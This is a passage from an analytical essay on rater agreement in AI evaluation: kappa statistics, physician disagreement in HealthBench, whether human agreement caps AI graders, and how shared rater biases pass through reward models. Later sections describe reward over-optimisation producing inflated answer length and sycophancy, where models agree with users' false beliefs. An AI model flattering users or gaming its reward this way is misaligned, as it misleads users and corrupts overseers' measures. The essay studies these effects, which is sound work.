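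Wang and colleagues used almost the same procedure for HelpSteer3-Preference and report a kappa of 0.890, which they attribute to recruitment, quality control and filtering together. They compare this with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but the two figures don't seem directly comparable, because the new one includes pairs with an average preference of zero and the older one excludes them. With those pairs included, the older figure is 0.843. Because both figures were calculated after heavy filtering, neither measures how often two of the raters would agree on a new request.

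The researchers have a reasonable case for filtering out pairs on which raters disagree widely, because a single label for such a pair will often be wrong and a reward model trained on it may learn the error. Filtering also works well when raters make mistakes independently, because the labels that disagree with the majority are then usually wrong. Wang and colleagues chose the two-point limit in HelpSteer2 as a compromise, because they recognised that some differences between raters came from preference rather than misunderstanding.

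The labels alone don't show whether a disagreement is a mistake or reflects a lasting minority taste, and if it is taste, filtering removes the minority's views. Either way, the next rater would be no more likely to agree with the last one, because the remaining raters still read the instructions as they did before.

Clearer instructions change how raters label new items. If a guideline specifies whether a new job counts as a way to regain enthusiasm, two raters who previously disagreed can apply the same rule to the next answer, and everybody's labels stay in the dataset. Other people can also read the rule and object to it. When a rating is discarded, the published labels don't show it, and the reason behind it is usually lost.

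Better guidelines and the removal of disputed items or raters can raise the final agreement figure by the same amount. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed their most disputed pairs, kappa rose by about as much as it might after a substantial improvement in the guidelines. In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, filtering by rater changed some of the majority verdicts. To measure the effect of new guidelines, a developer can randomly assign raters to the old or new version, have both groups label the same fresh items, and calculate agreement before removing any items or raters.

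## How much disagreement remains under a detailed rubric?

Experts disagree fairly often even when they work from a written checklist. The best-documented case is HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the test contains 5,000 health conversations and that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Physicians wrote the rubrics and also graded some of the models' responses by hand, so OpenAI could check its AI grader against their grades.

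For each judgement, a physician read a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, then marked the criterion as met or not met. A criterion might be that the response sends someone with warning signs to emergency care. The physicians did not have to weigh criteria against each other or choose a point on a scale, which are two common causes of disagreement.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians using 34 criteria. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion, and exactly two physicians judged 94% of the cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

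That leaves less agreement above chance than it seems to, because physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Counted by pairs of physicians, disagreement was about 22%, so

Pe = 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646

κ = (0.78 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.38

This kappa is calculated from the published rates; Borgohain and Mariathas do not report it. The same rates give an AC1 of 0.66. In *JHealthBench-L*, the Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed slightly less often, on 75.6% of 911 items, but their kappa was 0.51 because their labels were more evenly balanced.

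### What is in the remainder?

Borgohain and Mariathas used a method based on generalizability theory to split the variation in the labels into three parts. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% and differences between criteria for 15.8%, while neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

They interpret this remainder as noise, using two terms from a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. "Pattern noise" is one physician's own reaction to a particular case, and "occasion noise" is the same physician's inconsistency from one day to the next.

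But their model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between responses. Suppose one response tells the user to call an ambulance and another doesn't, and every physician marks the emergency criterion as met for the first and not met for the second. The physicians agree completely, but because the criterion is the same and they are equally strict, the difference between the responses ends up in the remainder.

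The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in labels is disagreement about the same case. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, a pair of labels has a variance of 0 when they match and 0.5 when they differ. With 22% of pairs in disagreement, the average variance within a case is 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11. The total variance is about 0.18, so disagreement accounts for roughly 61% of it, including the 2.4% from general strictness.

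| Source of variation | Borgohain and Mariathas | With the remainder divided (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' general strictness | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Criteria | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Differences between cases that physicians agree on | not separated | about 23% |
| Other disagreement about the same case | not separated | about 59% |

More than a quarter of what was counted as noise is therefore agreement. The other main finding still holds: differences in how strictly physicians grade explain very little of the disagreement. Seven physicians had unusual grading patterns, and removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

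The 59% could reflect either lasting differences of opinion or inconsistency, because no physician graded the same case twice. Inconsistency might be a large part of it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Better criteria or better test cases?

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases would split the physicians, and mostly failed. Medical specialty made little difference, and response length had no clear effect. A model given numerical summaries of each case's full text did no better than guessing.

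Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed more about those in between. This finding is partly circular because the researchers measured quality as the share of physicians who passed a response, so a response that half of them passed is by definition one they disagreed about. When the researchers left the judgement in question out of the quality measure, the share of variation that quality explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%.

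Missing information was a more useful predictor of disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the prompts by type of uncertainty. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out relevant details or phrased the question ambiguously, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty (odds ratio 2.55). They split on 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain but the prompt was complete (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). This may be because two physicians can be unsure what the right treatment is and still agree that a response admits the uncertainty.

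The tags explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most of the disagreement would remain even with better prompts. This figure understates what better prompts might do. Two graders either agree or disagree on a case, so even knowing the exact risk of disagreement would leave most of the variation to chance. If half of all cases had a 10% risk of disagreement and the other half had a 35% risk, knowing which half a case belonged to would explain only 9% of the variation.

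The tagged set has 8,526 cases, with an overall disagreement rate of about 19%. Of these cases, 3,420 have missing or ambiguous information. If graders had split on those only as often as on the cases without uncertainty, the overall rate would have been about 13%, which is about 30% fewer splits. This estimate is probably optimistic, because prompts with missing details may differ in other ways, including which criteria apply to them.

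Filling in a prompt's missing details also prevents it from testing whether a model asks for the context it needs. HealthBench has a theme for this, and physicians disagreed on it more than on any other theme (30.0%). For prompts in that theme, it would make more sense to change the rubric to list the details a good response must ask for.

Borgohain and Mariathas are pessimistic about rubrics, and say that better ones alone "will not move the ceiling." The criterion used in a case explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and raters split slightly more often on criteria worded as value judgements than on factual ones.

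Their data can't support a claim that strong. They compared 34 existing criteria with each other, and about 70% of the criterion texts were of the value-judgement kind. If the criteria are all similarly vague, the differences between them will be small even if rewriting them would help a lot. Nobody in this dataset graded the same responses under an old and a new wording, as Röttger and colleagues' raters did for hate speech.

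Wording may matter more than the paper's main figures suggest. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician a separate level of strictness on each criterion, this accounted for about half of the 15.8% previously attributed to the criteria. If that is right, about 8 of the 59 points in the table's last row come from physicians who consistently read the same criterion differently. Clearer wording should help most with this kind of disagreement.

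### Experts in other fields

Experts who compare research reports agree about as well. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 16 people with at least a master's degree chose the better of two long AI-written reports. Three of them judged each of the 5,651 comparisons. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time (Fleiss' kappa 0.428), and all three agreed on 57.8% of the comparisons. Kappa was highest for law (0.503) and lowest for the arts (0.348).

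These experts used detailed guidelines to judge how well each report matched the request and how useful, complete and coherent it was. The guidelines included examples of good and bad signs for each quality and a warning not to reward length, formatting or the number of citations. Before starting, the experts had to match at least 80% of the researchers' choices on 20 practice pairs. They also had to read both reports in full, and the project flagged anyone who finished a pair in under three minutes.

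The researchers left some room for disagreement on purpose. They ranked the four qualities for breaking ties but gave them no fixed weights, because they wanted to learn how people trade the qualities off. They also kept only the two best reports for each request, so many pairs were close, and they did not allow tied verdicts. A kappa of 0.43 under these conditions doesn't show that the experts were careless or that their guidelines failed.

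OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found a similar level of agreement among much more experienced people. Professionals from 44 occupations compared pieces of work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience, and grading one comparison took over an hour. The graders agreed 71% of the time. When other experts rated a sample of tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings.

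Psychiatrists agreed much less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 responses to invented mental health messages, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The rubric described each score, and the raters had a 90-minute calibration session with practice ratings. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed more on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts than on those about ADHD.

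Unlike in HealthBench, individual strictness mattered a lot. Correlation was lowest for "boundaries", or how clearly a response set out the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this scale, and later explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

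Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203. The scores mostly reflect a constant gap between raters' standards, which is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither rater distinguished between responses. The negative value therefore doesn't establish Jafari and colleagues' claim that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low.

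Jafari and colleagues argue that such gaps come from coherent clinical philosophies and that better measurement can't resolve them. The interviews support the first claim for boundaries. The evidence from the harm scales is less convincing because the paper describes 5 as the best score in one place and as the most harmful in another, so it's unclear whether the strictest psychiatrist found the responses the most dangerous or the safest.

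The second part is true of the psychiatrists' views but may not be true of their labels. Adding one sentence to the rubric on whether a response must say that it comes from an AI would probably have removed most of the gap on boundaries.

Agreement was much higher with a more tightly written rubric in the same field. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a safety test for mental health chatbots whose developers narrowed the questions and arranged them in a set flow. After calibration, clinicians reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 on simulated conversations. The whole difference can't be credited to the rubric, because the conversations, raters and statistic also differed, and agreement is easier when some conversations are plainly unsafe. Still, the result is evidence that clinicians can agree about mental health responses.

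### Is human agreement a ceiling for AI graders?

Researchers often treat the agreement between people as the best that an AI grader could achieve. Borgohain and Mariathas write that physician disagreement sets a "structural ceiling", and the report-comparison study calls its experts' 71.4% agreement a "practical upper bound". This sounds reasonable, because if two physicians disagree, a machine can hardly agree with both.

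A grader can usually agree with physicians more often than physicians agree with each other. Suppose that in every case 87% of physicians would give one label and 13% would give the other. Two physicians picked at random would then agree about 78% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² = 0.77, or 0.78 using the unrounded shares), which is close to HealthBench's actual rate. A grader that always gave the majority's label would agree with a random physician 87% of the time. Its rate is higher because only the physician can depart from the majority, whereas either member of a pair of physicians can.

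If physicians were unanimous on 56% of HealthBench cases and evenly divided on the other 44%, two physicians would agree 78% of the time, and no grader could do better. The ceiling is never lower than the rate at which people agree with each other. If physicians judge independently, the ceiling for HealthBench is between 78% and 87%, but two labels per case are too few to narrow that range.

The same reasoning applies to a study of research reports, in which researchers trained a model to write rubrics. An AI grader using these rubrics picked the experts' preferred report 65.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that the remaining errors came largely from ambiguous pairs, not from limits of the model. But they tested against the majority vote of three experts, which is steadier than one expert's choice. The best possible score against such votes is between 71.4% and about 92%, depending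 on how evenly experts split on each pair, so the model may have had a lot of room to improve.

In 2017, long before AI graders were common, Boguslav and Cohen's *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* questioned the assumption that agreement between people sets a ceiling for systems that process biomedical text. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) recounts that Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems that had exceeded the agreement between people.

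Richie and colleagues then simulated two inconsistent raters and trained a simple model on their labels. Kappa was 0.16 between the two raters but 0.35 between the model and the raters, because the model learned the pattern behind their labels without copying their lapses. The gap widened when one rater was stricter than the other, since the model learned a standard between the two. In their second experiment, the model agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other in 46 of the 54 conditions. It agreed with them less only when they used information that wasn't available to the model, and in most of those conditions the researchers had also made the model's choices random.

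Real graders show the same effect. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images, with an average pairwise weighted kappa of 0.531. The AI grader's kappa with each person was between 0.532 and 0.581, but its kappa with their majority verdict was 0.729, higher than between any two people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) likewise found that models agreed better with the majority of three people than with the individuals, by about 0.08 in alpha. A grader may therefore beat human agreement only because a majority verdict is easier to match than one person's scores, so a fair test also scores each person against the majority of the others.

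HealthBench's own grader is a less clear case. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) defines as the average of two scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", each calculated as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP, FP and FN are the number of times the grader gave that label correctly, gave it wrongly and missed it. Based on the published rates, two physicians would score about 0.69 against each other. GPT-4.1 therefore matched a physician about as well as another physician did, which is not evidence that it had reached a limit.

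An average can also hide mistakes on easy cases. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each response, and all five agreed about a quarter of the time. Even on those responses, where human disagreement can't explain the AI grader's errors, its agreement with the raters was 0.93 for yes/no labels and only 0.63 on a graded scale. Borgohain and Mariathas sensibly suggest reporting agreed and disputed cases separately.

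Some developers set an even lower standard. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) accepted its grader if the grader did at least as well as the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores. This is a reasonable test of whether the grader can stand in for a physician, but it doesn't test whether either of them is right.

A grader can rightly agree with people more than they agree with each other if their errors are mostly independent and the grader has learned what their judgments have in common. It could also be right when the majority is wrong, for example by catching a dangerous drug dose that both physicians missed, but then its measured agreement would fall. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests graders by replacing one person's labels with the grader's and measuring whether the panel still agrees as well. Graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations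 of grader and dataset, often with higher agreement than before. The paper acknowledges that, without known correct answers, this test can't show that the grader is better than the person it replaced.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) offers a more hopeful result, a proof that accuracy against combined human labels can be a lower bound on true accuracy. This bound can't hold when the grader repeats the raters' mistakes, because a perfect copy of the raters would score 100% against their labels however often they were wrong.

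Medicine at least has some standards that don't come from the raters. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the criteria of HealthBench Professional, a related test, with published clinical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28. An AI model did most of the checking, and the researchers allow for an error rate of up to 3%. If the 28 are real contradictions, physicians and graders who apply those criteria perfectly will agree on the wrong answer.

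## Can raters agree closely and still be wrong together?

Raters can agree more closely and become less accurate at the same time. A simple model of a rating shows how:

rating = true quality + shared error + individual error

The shared error is the same for every rater but varies between responses, such as extra credit that everyone gives to long answers. The individual error differs from rater to rater. Let T, S and E be the variances of the three parts across many responses, and assume the parts are uncorrelated, so the variance of a rating is T + S + E.

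Two raters' scores match because of everything the raters have in common, including their shared error. The reliability of one rating is therefore

reliability = (T + S) / (T + S + E)

The squared correlation between a rating and true quality, which measures validity, counts only T:

validity = T / (T + S + E)

Suppose there is no shared error and T and E are both 1. Reliability and validity are then both 0.50. If the raters acquire a shared error with a variance of 1, reliability rises to 0.67, while validity falls to 0.33. A developer who saw only the agreement figure would think the ratings had improved.

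Hiring more raters helps less than the agreement figure suggests. Averaging five ratings cuts the individual variance to 0.2, so reliability rises to 2/2.2, or 0.91, but validity reaches only 1/2.2, or 0.45. Validity can't exceed 0.50, however many raters the developer adds. Without the shared error, five raters would reach 0.83 on both measures.

These results assume that the shared error is unrelated to quality. Longer answers are often better, so a preference for length may be partly justified. If the shared error in the example has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the validity of one rating is 0.56, higher than with no shared error, because the raters mostly exaggerate real differences. If the correlation is −0.5, validity drops to 0.13 but reliability is 0.50, the same as without the shared error, so the drop would not show up in the agreement figure.

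*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer detailed responses for good reasons, and that some users ask for them, so nobody knows how much of the preference for length is an error.

A constant error, such as every rater scoring every response one point too high, has no variance and doesn't change how responses rank, so it matters only when scores are compared with a pass mark.

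### When a rubric helps and when it harms

A rubric can shrink individual errors and enlarge a shared one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many ratings the developer averages. For a single response, let b be the error that all raters share and s the standard deviation of their individual errors. If the individual errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average of n ratings is

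mean squared error = b² + s²/n

Extra ratings reduce only the second term. The table compares hypothetical loose instructions, which produce a small shared error and large individual errors, with a hypothetical rubric that does the reverse.

| Ratings averaged | Loose instructions (b = 0.2, s = 1.0) | Rubric (b = 0.5, s = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
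| 10 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The rubric gives more accurate results with fewer than four raters, ties at four and does worse with more. The break-even point is the difference between the two values of s² divided by the difference between the two values of b², here 0.84/0.21. If the rubric's shared error, b, were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the rubric would be more accurate with up to 16 raters.

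Most rating projects collect between one and five ratings per item, and with so few ratings the rubric is the better choice for some purposes. For example, if one person decides whether an answer is too dangerous to show, individual error is the main risk.

Training a reward model is different because the model learns from all the comparisons together. If raters favour length on ten thousand prompts, the model can learn that preference from all of them, while the raters' individual errors largely cancel out. For an error that follows a recognisable feature such as length, the relevant n is therefore closer to the number of labels in the dataset than to the number of raters per response. Even a developer who collects one label per comparison could end up near the bottom of the table, where loose instructions do better.

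The psychologist Daniel Kahneman makes a similar point in *Beyond cognitive biases* (2021), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview. He says that large machine-learning systems in effect learn from the average of many human judgements, and that averaging removes the noise but keeps the bias.

### The case for reducing noise anyway

Kahneman nevertheless argues in *Noise* (2021), written with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, that organisations should work much harder to reduce noise. Borgohain and Mariathas took their terms for physicians' disagreement from that book.

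Their argument starts from the equation above with n = 1. As Kahneman explains in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, so reducing noise always reduces error if bias stays the same. Suppose a rubric reduced s from 1.0 to 0.4 and left b at 0.2. The error of a single rating would fall from 1.04 to 0.20, and the rubric would produce less error than the loose instructions with any number of raters.

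Hai-Jew's (2023) review, *Improving human decision-making by reducing bias and noise*, quotes the book's warning that some ways of reducing noise might "produce systematic bias". In their summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein answer that if one technique doesn't suit a situation, an organisation can try another. For a developer, that would mean replacing a bad rubric with a better one instead of going back to loose instructions.

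Lower noise also makes bias easier to detect. Suppose a developer has responses with known correct scores and wants to detect a shared bias of 0.2. The average of n ratings has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of individual ratings. The bias equals two standard errors at 16 ratings if s is 0.4, and at 100 ratings if s is 1.0. These are minimums, because a check of that size would detect the bias only about half the time. By the same rule, the rubric's larger bias of 0.5 would show up after about three ratings if s is 0.4.

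But this works only if someone knows the correct scores and checks the ratings against them. Otherwise the bias stays in the labels and the agreement looks reassuring.

Some ratings have no correct score to check against. Hai-Jew quotes the book's statement that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", since error depends on a true value. Choosing the better of two pieces of career advice is arguably such a judgement. A developer can still calculate b by choosing a reference, such as users' preferences after they have tried the advice, but a different reference could give a different b from the same ratings.

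A critic of rubrics can accept this algebra, because it doesn't determine whether real guidelines push raters towards the same error. The dispute is about whether a particular rubric changes the bias, and whether anyone checks.

### What a reward model learns from each kind of error

OpenAI turned raters' choices into rewards using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is σ(d), where σ is the logistic function and d is the gap between the answers' scores. If a short answer is better than a long one by d = 0.3, raters will choose the short answer 57.4% of the time, and with enough labels the reward model will recover that gap.

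Now suppose that a fraction f of the labels flip at random. If P is the original probability that raters choose the short answer, the new probability is

P′ = (1 − f)P + f(1 − P)

which rearranges to

P′ − ½ = (1 − 2f)(P − ½)

As long as the fraction of flipped labels, f, is below 0.5, the short answer wins more often than it loses. If 20% of labels flip, it wins 54.5% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.18 instead of 0.3. A true gap of 2 shrinks to about 0.99. Both preferences weaken but keep their direction, and the larger gap remains larger. At f = 0.5 the labels carry no information about either preference, and above that the learned preferences reverse.

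With three or more answers, the flipped probabilities no longer fit a single set of scores exactly. But if raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by total wins, and random flips don't change that ranking on average.

A shared bonus for length affects the reward differently. Suppose every rater judges a longer answer as if it were 0.5 better than it is. The short answer's advantage becomes

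0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2

Raters now choose the shorter answer only 45.0% of the time, and the reward model scores the longer answer 0.2 higher. More labels only make this result more certain. The same reversal happens on every pair where the shorter answer is better by less than 0.5.

The bonus barely changes agreement on this pair. Two raters would make the same choice 51.1% of the time without it and 50.5% with it. If the longer answer were better by 0.3, the bonus would raise their agreement to 57.2%. Averaged over both kinds of pair, the bonus makes raters agree more, although they now choose wrongly more often than not when the shorter answer is better.

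The bonus distorts the results because the raters share it. If half of them overvalued long answers by 0.5 and the other half undervalued them by 0.5, the short answer would win 57.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as with unbiased raters.

### What happens when training pushes harder

The last step of training raises the reward while limiting how far the language model moves from its earlier version. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known mathematical solution to this problem. The ideal trained model multiplies the earlier probability of each answer y by an amount that grows with its reward:

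new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr(x, y))

Here β is the strength of the training. A higher β lets the model move further in pursuit of reward.

Suppose the model at first writes the short and long answers equally often. The table applies the formula to the three rewards from the example and gives the share of short answers, the better ones, after training.

| Labels | Learned advantage of the short answer | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
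|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 57% | 82% | 95% |
| 20% flipped at random | 0.18 | 54% | 71% | 86% |
| Shared length bonus | −0.20 | 45% | 27% | 12% |

When labels are flipped at random, a developer can make up for the weaker reward by training harder, but with the shared bonus, harder training makes the model worse. A 55% to 45% preference among the raters becomes 88% to 12% in the model's behaviour.

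Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. For weak training, the change in how often a model shows some behaviour is approximately

change ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it)

where p is how often the model showed the behaviour before. The term p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and close to zero when the model almost never does the thing in question. A biased reward therefore has little to work on if the original model rarely produced the favoured kind of answer. Under strong training the averages matter less, and a few answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the change.

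Their analysis also shows that a majority of biased choices does not always produce a biased reward. The result depends on the average of the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), over pairs with one flattering and one honest answer, where P is how often raters choose the flattering one. Suppose that raters choose the flattering answer 60% of the time on nine pairs, but only 1% of the time on a tenth, where it is dangerously wrong. The first nine pairs contribute 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.60, so the average is about −0.09, and the reward model will, on average, slightly favour the honest answers.

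The proof assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can represent any score, and training that reaches the ideal solution. Real systems meet none of these conditions, so experiments are needed to show how far the reasoning holds.

### Experiments with wrong labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and trained two reward models of very different sizes. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected answers for the small model, and swapping 33% halved it for the large one. The flip formula predicts halving at 25% for small gaps and about 20% for a gap of 2, so the results are of the same order as the predictions.

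Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model picks the answer that raters chose, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong. For the small model, it stayed above 61% when 30% were wrong and reached chance only at 50%. This also fits the formula, because accuracy depends on which answer scores higher, not by how much.

Wu then tested the reward models by best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The benefit of selection fell as the share of wrong labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. Selection depends only on the order of the rewards, so with a limited number of labels, random errors evidently change some of that order as well as shrinking the gaps between rewards. The corrupted reward models still gave higher scores as N increased, so a developer who watched only those scores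 would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

Wu judged the selected answers with the reward model trained on the unswapped labels. This is a reasonable way to measure the harm from added noise, but it could not reveal a bias the original raters shared, because the reward model would have learned that bias too.

Random errors may even create a bias. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. At that point the labels contain no information about length or anything else, so the preference for long answers must come from the model or its training, not from the raters. Averaging over many labels therefore removes less of the effect of noise in practice than it does in the algebra.

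The effect of the errors also depended on which pairs were mislabelled. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels on the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, almost nothing useful remained of the reward, while the same number of swaps on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. Wu argues that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns, and that judgements on them are also the easiest to disturb.

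The evidence for the second claim comes from AI graders, which more readily accepted a false statement about their earlier choice when their preference had been weak. In a separate test, Wu secretly showed 50 raters the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. The raters didn't notice the switch in 91% of 200 trials. This suggests that raters' explanations are a poor check on their labels, but it doesn't show that their original choices were wrong.

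*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, the score was 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.722 with 75%. With only random labels it was 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The share of wrong labels was probably lower than these percentages, since a random label on a two-way choice is right half the time, so 75% random labels would mean about 37.5% wrong labels.

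The same experiment included a systematic shift in the labels, which left scores almost unchanged. The paper describes this as robustness to calibration errors. But the shift is more like adding a point to every response than giving long responses a bonus, so the result isn't evidence that reward models can withstand a shared preference for a feature such as length.

Random error still does harm, even when reward models can tolerate it. In a simulation for *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), noisier comparisons led to higher regret, which is the true reward lost by relying on the learned reward. Noise in real data may be severe. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. If those errors were random flips, a reward model would learn only about a fifth of a small gap in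 reward between two responses. But the estimate depends on each pair having a right answer, and some of the supposed errors may be differences of taste.

The same paper notes that errors in preference data are unevenly spread, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Under the flip formula, if 45% of labels are wrong on difficult prompts and 10% on easy ones, the reward model still learns the right direction on both. But if 60% are wrong on pairs where one answer contains a subtle false claim, the model learns to prefer the answer with the claim. An error rate above one half on a recognisable kind of pair is a shared bias, even if the average error rate across the dataset looks tolerable.

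### Longer answers

Amplification is easiest to see in length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using a standard reinforcement-learning method and a reward that favoured length. Its average answer on a set of difficult user requests grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). A second training version, designed to prevent this growth, raised the model's score on the same requests from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. The paper describes the quality gains as comparable or better, so most of the extra length seems to have been unnecessary.

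*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that answers under one common training method grew until they approached the model's maximum output length. A stricter penalty for moving away from the original model kept them shorter, as the formula for β would predict. The paper attributes the growth to raters' preference for detail and cites earlier reports of the pattern from 2023 and 2024.

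Raters are a plausible source of the preference for long answers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that they may unconsciously associate longer answers with better ones and pass the association on to the reward model. But growth in length during training shows only that the reward favours long answers, not that raters caused the preference. In Wu's experiment, a reward model came to favour length without any influence from the raters.

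A cleaner test, which none of these experiments ran, would add a known bonus for length to one set of labels and the same number of random errors to another, then train a model on each.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier work that found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and traced part of it to human labels, because raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues credit this finding to Sharma and colleagues (2024) and note that the preference held after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

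To test their theory, Shapira and colleagues added a false belief to factual questions, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses got a higher reward on average. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?"

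They then used best-of-N selection with a separate model. Selecting from more answers made the chosen one more likely to agree with the false belief on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the other prompts. The effect of optimisation followed the direction of the reward, as the theory predicts. A model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

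The experiment gives better evidence that a biased reward leads to biased behaviour than that biased raters lead to a biased reward. A reward model may score a false answer higher because raters liked agreement, or because it can't identify the correct answer and the agreeing response reads well. Results from the public reward models can't distinguish between these explanations. On most prompts the average reward favoured the correction, so the same training that increases flattery on some questions should reduce it on others.

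Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might reward agreement with a mistake. Raters may find a supportive answer kinder even when they know the user is wrong, or they may share the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as they did for PRISM, and weaker when somebody else rates them. They present this as a conjecture, and their experiments don't test it.

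## Do shared guidelines create a common bias?

To find out whether guidelines give raters a common error, a developer would have to change only the guidelines. Suppose 100 raters judge the same 200 pairs of answers to career questions. A random half of the raters get a rubric that lists "level of detail" as a criterion, and the other half get the same rubric without that line. If the first half choose longer answers more often, the added line is the likely cause, because the raters were split at random and judged the same pairs.

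That would show that the line changed the labels, but not that it made them worse. The developer also needs a standard that comes from neither rubric, such as users' reports, a month later, of which advice helped them. The line has created a bias if it moves the labels away from those reports, and corrected one if it moves them closer.

None of the most relevant studies fully tests this with human raters. Some change the instructions but don't compare the ratings with an outside standard. Another makes that comparison but gives all raters the same instructions. The only study that does both uses AI graders.

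### Examples that people copy

Guidelines usually teach a task partly through examples, and people can copy the examples more closely than the author intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of language-model test questions that crowdworkers had written after reading instructions with a few examples.

For each dataset, Parmar and colleagues identified the most common word pattern in the examples. On average, it appeared in 72.7% of the examples and about 60% of the items that workers then wrote. One set of questions tests whether a model knows how long events last. All three of its examples contain "how long", as do 87.6% of the workers' questions.

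These figures alone don't show that the workers were copying, because many of the patterns are ordinary English, such as "what" followed by "is" or "does", which workers would often have used anyway. In one reading-comprehension dataset, the pattern appears in only one of the seven examples but in about 40% of the questions, so the examples can hardly explain how common it is.

A small experiment in the paper's appendix gives better evidence. Ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks, using instructions with and without examples.

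| Task | Pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long events last | "How long" | 68% | 38% |
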